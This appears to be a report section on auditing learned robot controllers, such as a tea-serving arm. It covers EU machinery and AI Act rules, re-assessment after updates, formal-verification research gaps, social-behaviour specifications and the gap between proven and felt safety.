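Makers assess most machinery themselves and attach the CE mark, which indicates that the product meets EU requirements. The European Parliament lists six categories that a third party must assess. Two of them concern machine learning: safety components with self-evolving behaviour that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

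The tea arm's design can therefore determine who has to assess it. If a VLA chooses the movements and a hand-written shield keeps them safe, the maker can argue that no learned component performs a safety function. But the shield needs the position of the person's face, and if a neural network supplies it, the argument becomes much weaker. The rules give makers a reason to keep learned components out of the safety system.

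Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, notes that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving" and warns that the term covers more than many technologists would assume. A robot whose weights never change after training may therefore not be exempt. The small module in FEARL, which developers train and then verify, is a similar borderline case.

The third party must be a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to do these assessments. The maker can have it examine a sample of the design, approve the maker's whole quality system or check an individual machine. Under the European Union's rules, a notified body can't have designed, sold or installed the product, and it can't act as a consultant on it. Its assessors' pay can't depend on how many assessments they do or on the results. A firm that helped write the tea arm's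 formal requirements therefore couldn't certify the arm.

Buyers can check whether a notified body took part, because its identification number then follows the CE mark. The European Commission publishes a list of these bodies and the activities each may carry out.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI, and it originally covered AI in machinery. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). It removes machinery from the Act's direct high-risk duties (Council of the EU, 2026). The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, on subjects such as risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale.

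| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, such as emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for AI in other regulated products; the latest date for the matching machinery requirements |

Whether the requirements apply depends largely on whether a piece of AI is a "safety component". The amended Act excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or user assistance where safety isn't involved, but its definition includes any component whose failure endangers people. A VLA controlling a robot that carries scalding tea could burn someone if it fails, so the maker probably can't avoid the requirements by calling it a convenience feature. The maker could argue that a shield catches every dangerous failure, but would then need good evidence that it does.

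### When to audit again

The law requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the European Union defines narrowly. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective devices that change the safety control system or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

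Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. A care home that fits the tea arm with a knife might have to assess the arm again, but a private owner who does the same for personal use does not.

An update the manufacturer planned doesn't count as a substantial modification, even if it replaces every weight in the VLA. The manufacturer still has to keep its products in line with the requirements, but an auditor needs to apply a stricter test and check whether the change affects any assumption behind the evidence.

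If a planned update raises the tea arm's top speed from 0.25 to 0.50 m/s but leaves its brakes and reaction time unchanged, the arm must start braking 0.70 m from the face instead of 0.50 m. The safety argument fails if the update leaves this distance set to 0.50 m.

A good assurance case makes this test easier because it records which assumptions each piece of evidence needs. The auditor can then repeat only the work that the change affects:

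| Change | Evidence that no longer counts | Evidence that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| New VLA weights | Trials and ratings of the old behaviour | Shield tests that cover any command |
| New face detector | Camera error figures, shield tests and trials | Braking proof and measured stopping distance |
| Higher speed | Braking threshold, prediction margins, trials and ratings | Camera error figures, if the camera doesn't move with the arm |
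| New task, such as cutting fruit | The hazard list and every claim based on it | Measurements of the brakes and sensors |
| Continued learning | Trials of earlier behaviour | Proofs that cover everything the robot could learn |

A new face detector may be a much smaller program than a new VLA, but it is more disruptive in this table because the shield relies on it. Yang and colleagues point out that an error early in the chain changes the inputs for every later stage.

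A robot that keeps learning would be hard to audit by trials alone, since it could change after every delivery. Auditing is easier if the learning affects only preferences. The braking proof covers every positive speed, so the arm could learn a user's preferred pace without invalidating the proof, provided the learning can't change the shield's limits or the arm's top speed. FEARL's safety rules hold for every signal from the large controller, so replacing the VLA doesn't invalidate the certificate, though the shield may intervene more or less often.

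The Machinery Regulation similarly forbids changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while it learns. The original risk assessment must also cover hazards that the maker could foresee from the intended learning.

To detect changes, the auditor can start with the records the regulation requires. A machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely, and it must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. The log of safety software versions must cover five years. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the data behind software-based safety decisions must be kept for one year.

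The regulation requires the logs only so that the maker can demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks, so an independent auditor or an injured user may need another legal route to see them. The five-year log may also leave out versions of the VLA if the maker doesn't class it as safety software.

An auditor can fill part of the gap by storing a cryptographic fingerprint of all the robot's software, including the VLA's weights, and checking at each visit that the software still matches it. A fingerprint can't reveal a new use for the robot, so the auditor should also compare the tasks people request with the approved list. When the weights change, replaying a fixed set of recorded scenes before anyone repeats the trials shows how much the robot's choices have shifted.

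### What covers preferences

Little of safety law concerns people's preferences, but parts of the European Union's Machinery Regulation do. It requires makers to minimise the operator's discomfort and psychological stress, and to take account of the stress of sharing a space with a machine. Where relevant, machines with self-evolving behaviour must respond to people appropriately, including through gestures or facial expressions, and explain what they are going to do and why.

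These rules set a minimum standard of comfort, regardless of what a particular person wants. A robot arm could comply whether it serves tea slowly or quickly, even if the person in the chair strongly prefers one. The duty on discomfort concerns the operator, whom the regulation defines by tasks such as operating or cleaning the machine. Someone who asks the arm for tea probably counts as an operator, but a visitor at the same table probably doesn't.

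Two voluntary standards go a little further. Under BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, designers look for ethical hazards, such as deception or over-reliance, much as they would for physical ones. IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators. At one of the user levels, a person can ask the robot why it just did something. This helps people notice when a robot has misunderstood them, but a robot that explains every action perfectly could still approach faster than they like.

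For now, evidence about preferences has to come from the auditor's own tests and from users' ratings, ideally in a separate part of the assurance case. A tea arm that instead judged people's comfort from their faces could face the AI Act's full duties from December 2027. The Act treats emotion recognition as a high-risk use in its own right, and the exemption for machinery covers only AI that is high-risk because it is part of a product. Giving the arm a speed dial would not trigger those duties.

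## The research gaps that have been named, and how far they are closed

Even with all of this evidence, an auditor has no good method for answering some questions, such as whether a robot helps too much. Researchers have listed gaps like this in several agendas since 2020. In the verdicts below, a gap is closed if an auditor can apply a tested method to it, partly closed if existing methods solve only part of the problem or have worked only in simulation, and open otherwise.

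### What researchers have worked on

Azaiez and colleagues counted the formal methods that researchers applied to autonomous robots between 2007 and 2024. Their searches of IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and Google Scholar returned 20,764 results. They removed 919 duplicates, then used software to keep only the papers whose title, abstract and keywords mentioned formal methods, autonomy and some kind of robot or vehicle. That left 428 papers, which they cut to 181 after closer reading.

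| Formal approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Model checking | 130 |
| Runtime verification | 24 |
| Theorem proving | 18 |
| Synthesis of plans | 17 |
| Synthesis of controllers | 15 |
| Formal specification only | 6 |

The column adds up to 210 because some papers use more than one approach. The survey classes 31 papers (17%) as combining methods, compared with 13% in an earlier survey of work up to 2018. Coincidentally, the number of papers that apply formal methods to a learned component is also 31. These papers have become more common since 2018, but no year had more than six.

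Model checking dominates the work the survey found, but the survey's counts are a poor measure of progress. The search terms included model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving, which may have inflated the counts for those three methods. The survey didn't search Scopus or Springer's database directly, and it could export only 999 results from Google Scholar. The keyword filter probably removed relevant work. For example, it drops a paper that proves a robot safe with a control barrier function unless the title, abstract or keywords also contain a term such as "formal verification". The true number of papers on learned components is therefore probably higher than the survey's count. The survey also covers only robots that can move around, which may exclude an arm fixed to a table.

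Above all, each named gap needs to be compared with particular results, because a count of papers can't show whether a proof concerned people's safety or held on the physical robot.

### Auditing a robot while it learns

Bharadhwaj proposed that people watch a robot during training and replace its reward function when they dislike its behavior, and named three obstacles to doing so.

The first gap is the human time needed, since training can take days. SafeVLA avoided this by using software to record violations in far more simulated homes than any group of auditors could watch. Value alignment verification reduced the final test to a few questions, though its best results also came from simulation. The gap is partly closed, since software can count broken objects, but a person still has to judge whether a robot approached someone in an alarming way.

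Changing the reward during training is the second obstacle. A neural network trained towards a new goal can lose skills it learned for the old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Bharadhwaj suggested borrowing from continual learning, which studies this problem, or training several policies on different plausible rewards so that a change is less disruptive. SafeVLA provides some indirect evidence that training can tolerate a changing reward, because its kind of training normally adjusts the penalty weights along the way and still worked well. But adjusting a weight gradually is a smaller change than replacing the whole reward function, so this gap is also only partly closed. A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by learning people's preferences before training starts.

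The third obstacle, which Bharadhwaj considers the most important, is that the auditors need a good collection of replacement rewards. Weighted STL offers a family of safe ones, and people's comparisons can be used to select among them. This closes the gap only partly, because new weights can't add a concern that the formula leaves out. For example, if the auditors object to the tea passing over a laptop, someone has to rewrite the formula to include that concern.

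### Specifications, adaptation and human variability

Kress-Gazit and colleagues set three challenges for formal methods in human–robot interaction. The first is to write useful specifications. They found very few examples in 2020, but researchers have since produced more, including 117 formal requirements for a dressing robot. This gap is partly closed. Requirements about distance, timing and order are now routine to write, but those about trust and social behaviour are not.

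The second challenge is mutual adaptation, in which the person and the robot each change in response to the other. This makes people harder to read and to predict. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that people may show less emotion as a robot's novelty wears off, so a blank face in the third month could mean that someone is content or merely used to the tea arm. They also warn of feedback loops. If the arm slows down whenever someone leans in, the person may learn to lean in more often, which slows the arm further.

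Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues kept their safety margins valid while a simulated pedestrian reacted to a changing robot, but they needed a known limit on how strongly the pedestrian could react. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) reports that, over repeated trials with a robot, the average stayed stable on a safety index that includes how safe each person feels. That is weak evidence about what happens over months in a home. This gap is still open for adaptation over periods that long.

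The third challenge, human variability, is a gap that has been partly closed. Kress-Gazit and colleagues asked whether one simple model of a person is ever enough. It is enough for preventing a moving arm from hitting someone, because the proof requires only a maximum speed that nobody present will exceed. Preferences require a model of each person, which weighted STL can provide from about 50 comparisons. Ability is harder to model because it can change. Someone recovering from a stroke may need help to lift a cup in March but not in June, and the robot has to detect the difference.

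### What verification researchers asked for

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) presents the views of a working group of the engineering association IEEE. The table compares the group's main demands with existing and later work.

| Demand | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements that cover ethical, legal and social expectations | Partly closed | Rulebooks can rank such rules, but someone must first define terms such as "intrusive" |
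| Guarantees that link perception, decisions and movement | Open | FEARL certifies decisions for given sensor readings, but can't tell whether the readings are right |
| Suitable behaviour when conditions differ from those expected | Partly closed | Shields can brake or retreat, but stopping isn't always safe |
| Verification of planners and learned components | Partly closed | Tools can check plans and small networks, but not a whole VLA |
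| Assurance arguments suited to each audience | Open | IEEE 7001 sets levels of transparency, which doesn't ensure that users understand a proof |

The first demand is difficult to meet, as one of their examples shows. Suppose a self-driving car must have fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. Confirming this by road testing with 95% confidence would take about three million hours without an accident, or 1,000 cars driving for 125 full days, and the cars would be unverified the whole time. Engineers therefore break the target down into requirements for the sensors, the software and the brakes, but someone must then show that meeting all of these requirements achieves the target.

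Leahy and colleagues also want methods that distinguish a robot operating outside its intended conditions from a robot whose model of those conditions is wrong. If someone lunges at the tea arm faster than the assumed limit, the arm is outside its intended conditions and should retreat. If the arm's brakes have worn, it needs a repair, even though the person may be behaving as expected. A monitor that checks only the distance to the face would report the same violation in both cases. An engineer can separate the two causes by logging the person's speed and the arm's stopping distance, but there is no general method for causes that nobody anticipated.

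The newest of these agendas is *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop that Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and Cardoso organised in 2024. It lists combining evidence from proofs, simulations and physical tests as an unsolved problem, and raises the question of how to be sure that different techniques check the same property. The BERT 2 handover study illustrates the danger, because its simulator tested whether the sensors reported that the person was ready, not whether the person was ready. This gap is still open, and the workshop's timetable allows up to 10 years for shared benchmark cases and evidence templates, 10 to 20 years for reusable patterns for assurance cases, and more than 20 years for broad acceptance by regulators.

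### The responsible-robotics roadmap

Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, list 12 urgent gaps, eight less urgent ones and eight questions that deserve more attention. The list came out of a 2023 seminar of roboticists, philosophers and social scientists. Many of the items, such as insurance and the second-hand robot market, have little to do with a technical audit, but four matter directly:

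- **Requirements and tools for design and verification: partly closed.** FRET and Kind2 can take a requirement from structured English to a consistency check, but Kind2 crashed or timed out on parts of the dressing robot's set.
- **Test environments for harms that arise from interaction: partly closed.** Simulated households now test some social behaviour, though not with real people.
- **Working measures of predictability and understandability: open.** The roadmap defines a predictable robot as one that matches its user's expectations, and two users can expect different things.
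- **Resolving conflicts between values: partly closed.** A rulebook can record which value comes first, but a household still has to agree on the order.

Araiza-Illan and colleagues also argue that researchers undervalue robots that can detect their own failures. They compare two systems that estimate a vehicle's position. One is right 99% of the time but never detects its errors, so it gives the vehicle a wrong position without warning 1% of the time. The other is right only 90% of the time but detects 99% of its errors, so this happens only 0.1% of the time. They expect the first system to be much easier to publish.

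The second system is safer only if the vehicle can do something safe in the 9.9% of the time when it detects that its position is wrong. An auditor should therefore ask for three figures: how often the robot is wrong, how often it detects this, and how often it raises a false alarm.

The roadmap recommends that an independent organisation check a prototype before release, using seven procedures. These include practical tests, measurements, and reviews of the software and risk assessment, but not formal proof.

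### Specifying social failure

A robot can complete its task without hurting anyone and still behave badly. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that enters a room with a "Do Not Disturb" sign on the door. The paper treats the sign as part of the state of the world, like a wall or a closed door, so the robot can tell the user about it before going in.

Intrusion of this kind is fairly easy to specify:

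G(do_not_disturb → ¬enter_room)

An engineer can write a similar rule for personal space, using the largest stopping distance from the CALM study of a small humanoid:

G(¬invited → distance ≥ 1.47)

Both rules depend on perception. For example, a robot that fails to read the sign can't follow the first. The second also needs a definition of "invited", which might include a beckoning hand or a request made an hour earlier. Subject to these limits, the intrusion gap is partly closed.

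Excessive help is much harder to specify. A rehabilitation robot that keeps someone upright must otherwise stay out of the way, because the person has to do the work to recover. Too little help can make people frustrated and lead them to give up. A first attempt at a rule might be:

G(could_manage_alone → ¬robot_helps)

Whether someone "could manage alone" is hard to check because it concerns something that didn't happen. Once the robot lifts the cup, nobody can observe whether the person would have lifted it. An auditor therefore can't tell from even a perfect log which help was unnecessary, although a log can show every intrusion if the sensors work.

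An auditor can estimate how often the robot's help is unnecessary with an experiment. When failure would be harmless, for instance with an empty plastic cup, the robot withholds its help at random and records whether the person manages alone. If the person manages in 16 of 20 such cases, about 80% of the robot's help in similar situations was unnecessary, with a 95% interval of 58% to 92%. The person should agree to the experiment beforehand, and the auditor should ask how much effort the task took, because someone may manage alone but in pain. The experiment gives a rate for one person and one task but not a rule the robot can follow, so the problem of excessive help remains open.

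Social failures also differ in seriousness. Kress-Gazit and colleagues contrast stepping into someone's personal space with dropping an object that the person is helping to carry, and ask for metrics or partial orders that would let a robot fail gracefully. Rulebooks and preference automata already provide the mathematics, but people disagree about what the order should be. Some would rather have a robot interrupt their conversation than reach across them, and others would prefer the opposite.

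### Testing social judgement in simulation

In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) test social judgement without writing general rules. Their benchmark has 750 scored episodes over six simulated weeks of household life. A model controls a robot through commands such as "pick up" and "hand over", while language models play the residents. In one episode, a young child mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks for it. To pass, the robot must move the cup out of reach, because refusing alone would leave the child free to take it.

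The benchmark also tests whether the robot helps at the right time. For example, a resident might say "It's raining" while tying their shoes. The robot should bring a rain jacket if they have said earlier that they cycle to work, but the best response may be to bring nothing if they drive.

Only 273 of the 750 episodes need a language model to judge what the robot said. The other 477 (64%) rely on simple checks of where objects ended up or which commands the robot gave. The designers wrote each episode to have one appropriate outcome, so this share doesn't show that most social behaviour is easy to formalise. A check that the wine is out of the child's reach works for the episode it was written for, but it doesn't cover what the robot should do with a glass of wine when the child is asleep, and a formal specification would have to cover both situations.

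All the leading models did worst in the episodes about managing several people, especially when residents made competing requests. This matters for a tea arm shared by a user and a carer. The language-model judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 90% of the sampled scoring items, roughly as often as the annotators agreed with one another, so some of the remaining disagreement may reflect real differences of opinion about good manners.

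Employees of a robotics company and a games company ran the tests and trained one of the models tested. The simulated residents can complain but can't flinch, and the robot's commands don't specify how fast or how close it moves. The benchmark can therefore show whether a robot offers tea to the right person, but not whether it does so in a way that alarms them.

### Proven safety and felt safety

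A proof that an arm will stop in time doesn't make the person beside it feel safe. Salehi Fathabadi (2025), in *The Trust-Safety Divide*, argues that this happens because two groups of researchers work separately. Formal-methods researchers write proofs that a hospital manager can't read, and researchers who study trust rarely connect their findings to a safety guarantee. The proposed remedy is to define trustworthiness formally and verify it alongside safety:

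trustworthy(action, context, user) = explainable(action, user's expertise) ∧ predictable(action, task) ∧ safe(action, constraints)

The figures cited in support of the argument are weak evidence for it. They include survey findings that only 44% of people feel comfortable with businesses using AI and that 91% of organisations doubt they are ready to use AI safely. Both surveys are about AI in business and do not measure how people react to a robot with a safety proof. The paper's example of train operators overriding a verified control system is hypothetical.

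Lopez and colleagues provide better evidence for the gap. People found their robot arm more acceptable in some settings than in others, even though the safety guarantee was the same. The interviews in *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024) suggest that noise also matters. Three participants mentioned that a robot that didn't adapt to them was louder and more frightening than one that did. A proof about distance and braking wouldn't cover noise, though an engineer could easily add a limit on it.

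Those interviews also reveal a fault in the proposed definition. One participant liked the robot that didn't adapt because its constant speed and path made it predictable, but another found the adaptive robot more predictable. In Salehi Fathabadi's formula, predictability depends on the action and the task but not on the user, so it would be the same for both people. Adding the user to that term would fix the formula but would require measuring what each user expects.

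*Integrating Perceptions* comes closer to such a measurement. Its safety index contains a parameter learned for each person. People who felt calmer, more comfortable and better able to predict the robot also perceived it as safer. But someone who already feels safe may rate everything more favourably, so this association doesn't show that making a robot more predictable would make people feel safer. People also fell into distinct groups, so an average score could describe very few of them.

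An auditor needs to know whether people's trust in a robot rises and falls with its actual safety, because people who are made to feel as safe as possible might trust a dangerous robot. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, uses "assurance" for any property or behaviour of a system that raises or lowers a user's trust. By this definition, a friendly voice could count as an assurance even if the robot arm's brakes were worn. Israelsen also notes that nobody knew how well many informally designed assurances worked.

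Salehi Fathabadi lists whether formal verification improves people's trust as a question for future research and reports no experiment on it, so this gap is open. A study could have one robot arm make identical movements for three groups of people. The researchers would tell the first group nothing about the arm's safety, tell the second in plain words that it always stops before it can touch a face, and tell the third about a weaker guarantee, such as a limit on how hard it can hit. Both statements would have to be true of the arm. The researchers would then compare how close people sit and how safe they say they feel. If the second and third groups reacted in the same way, the explanations would be reassuring people without helping them understand what the proof covers.
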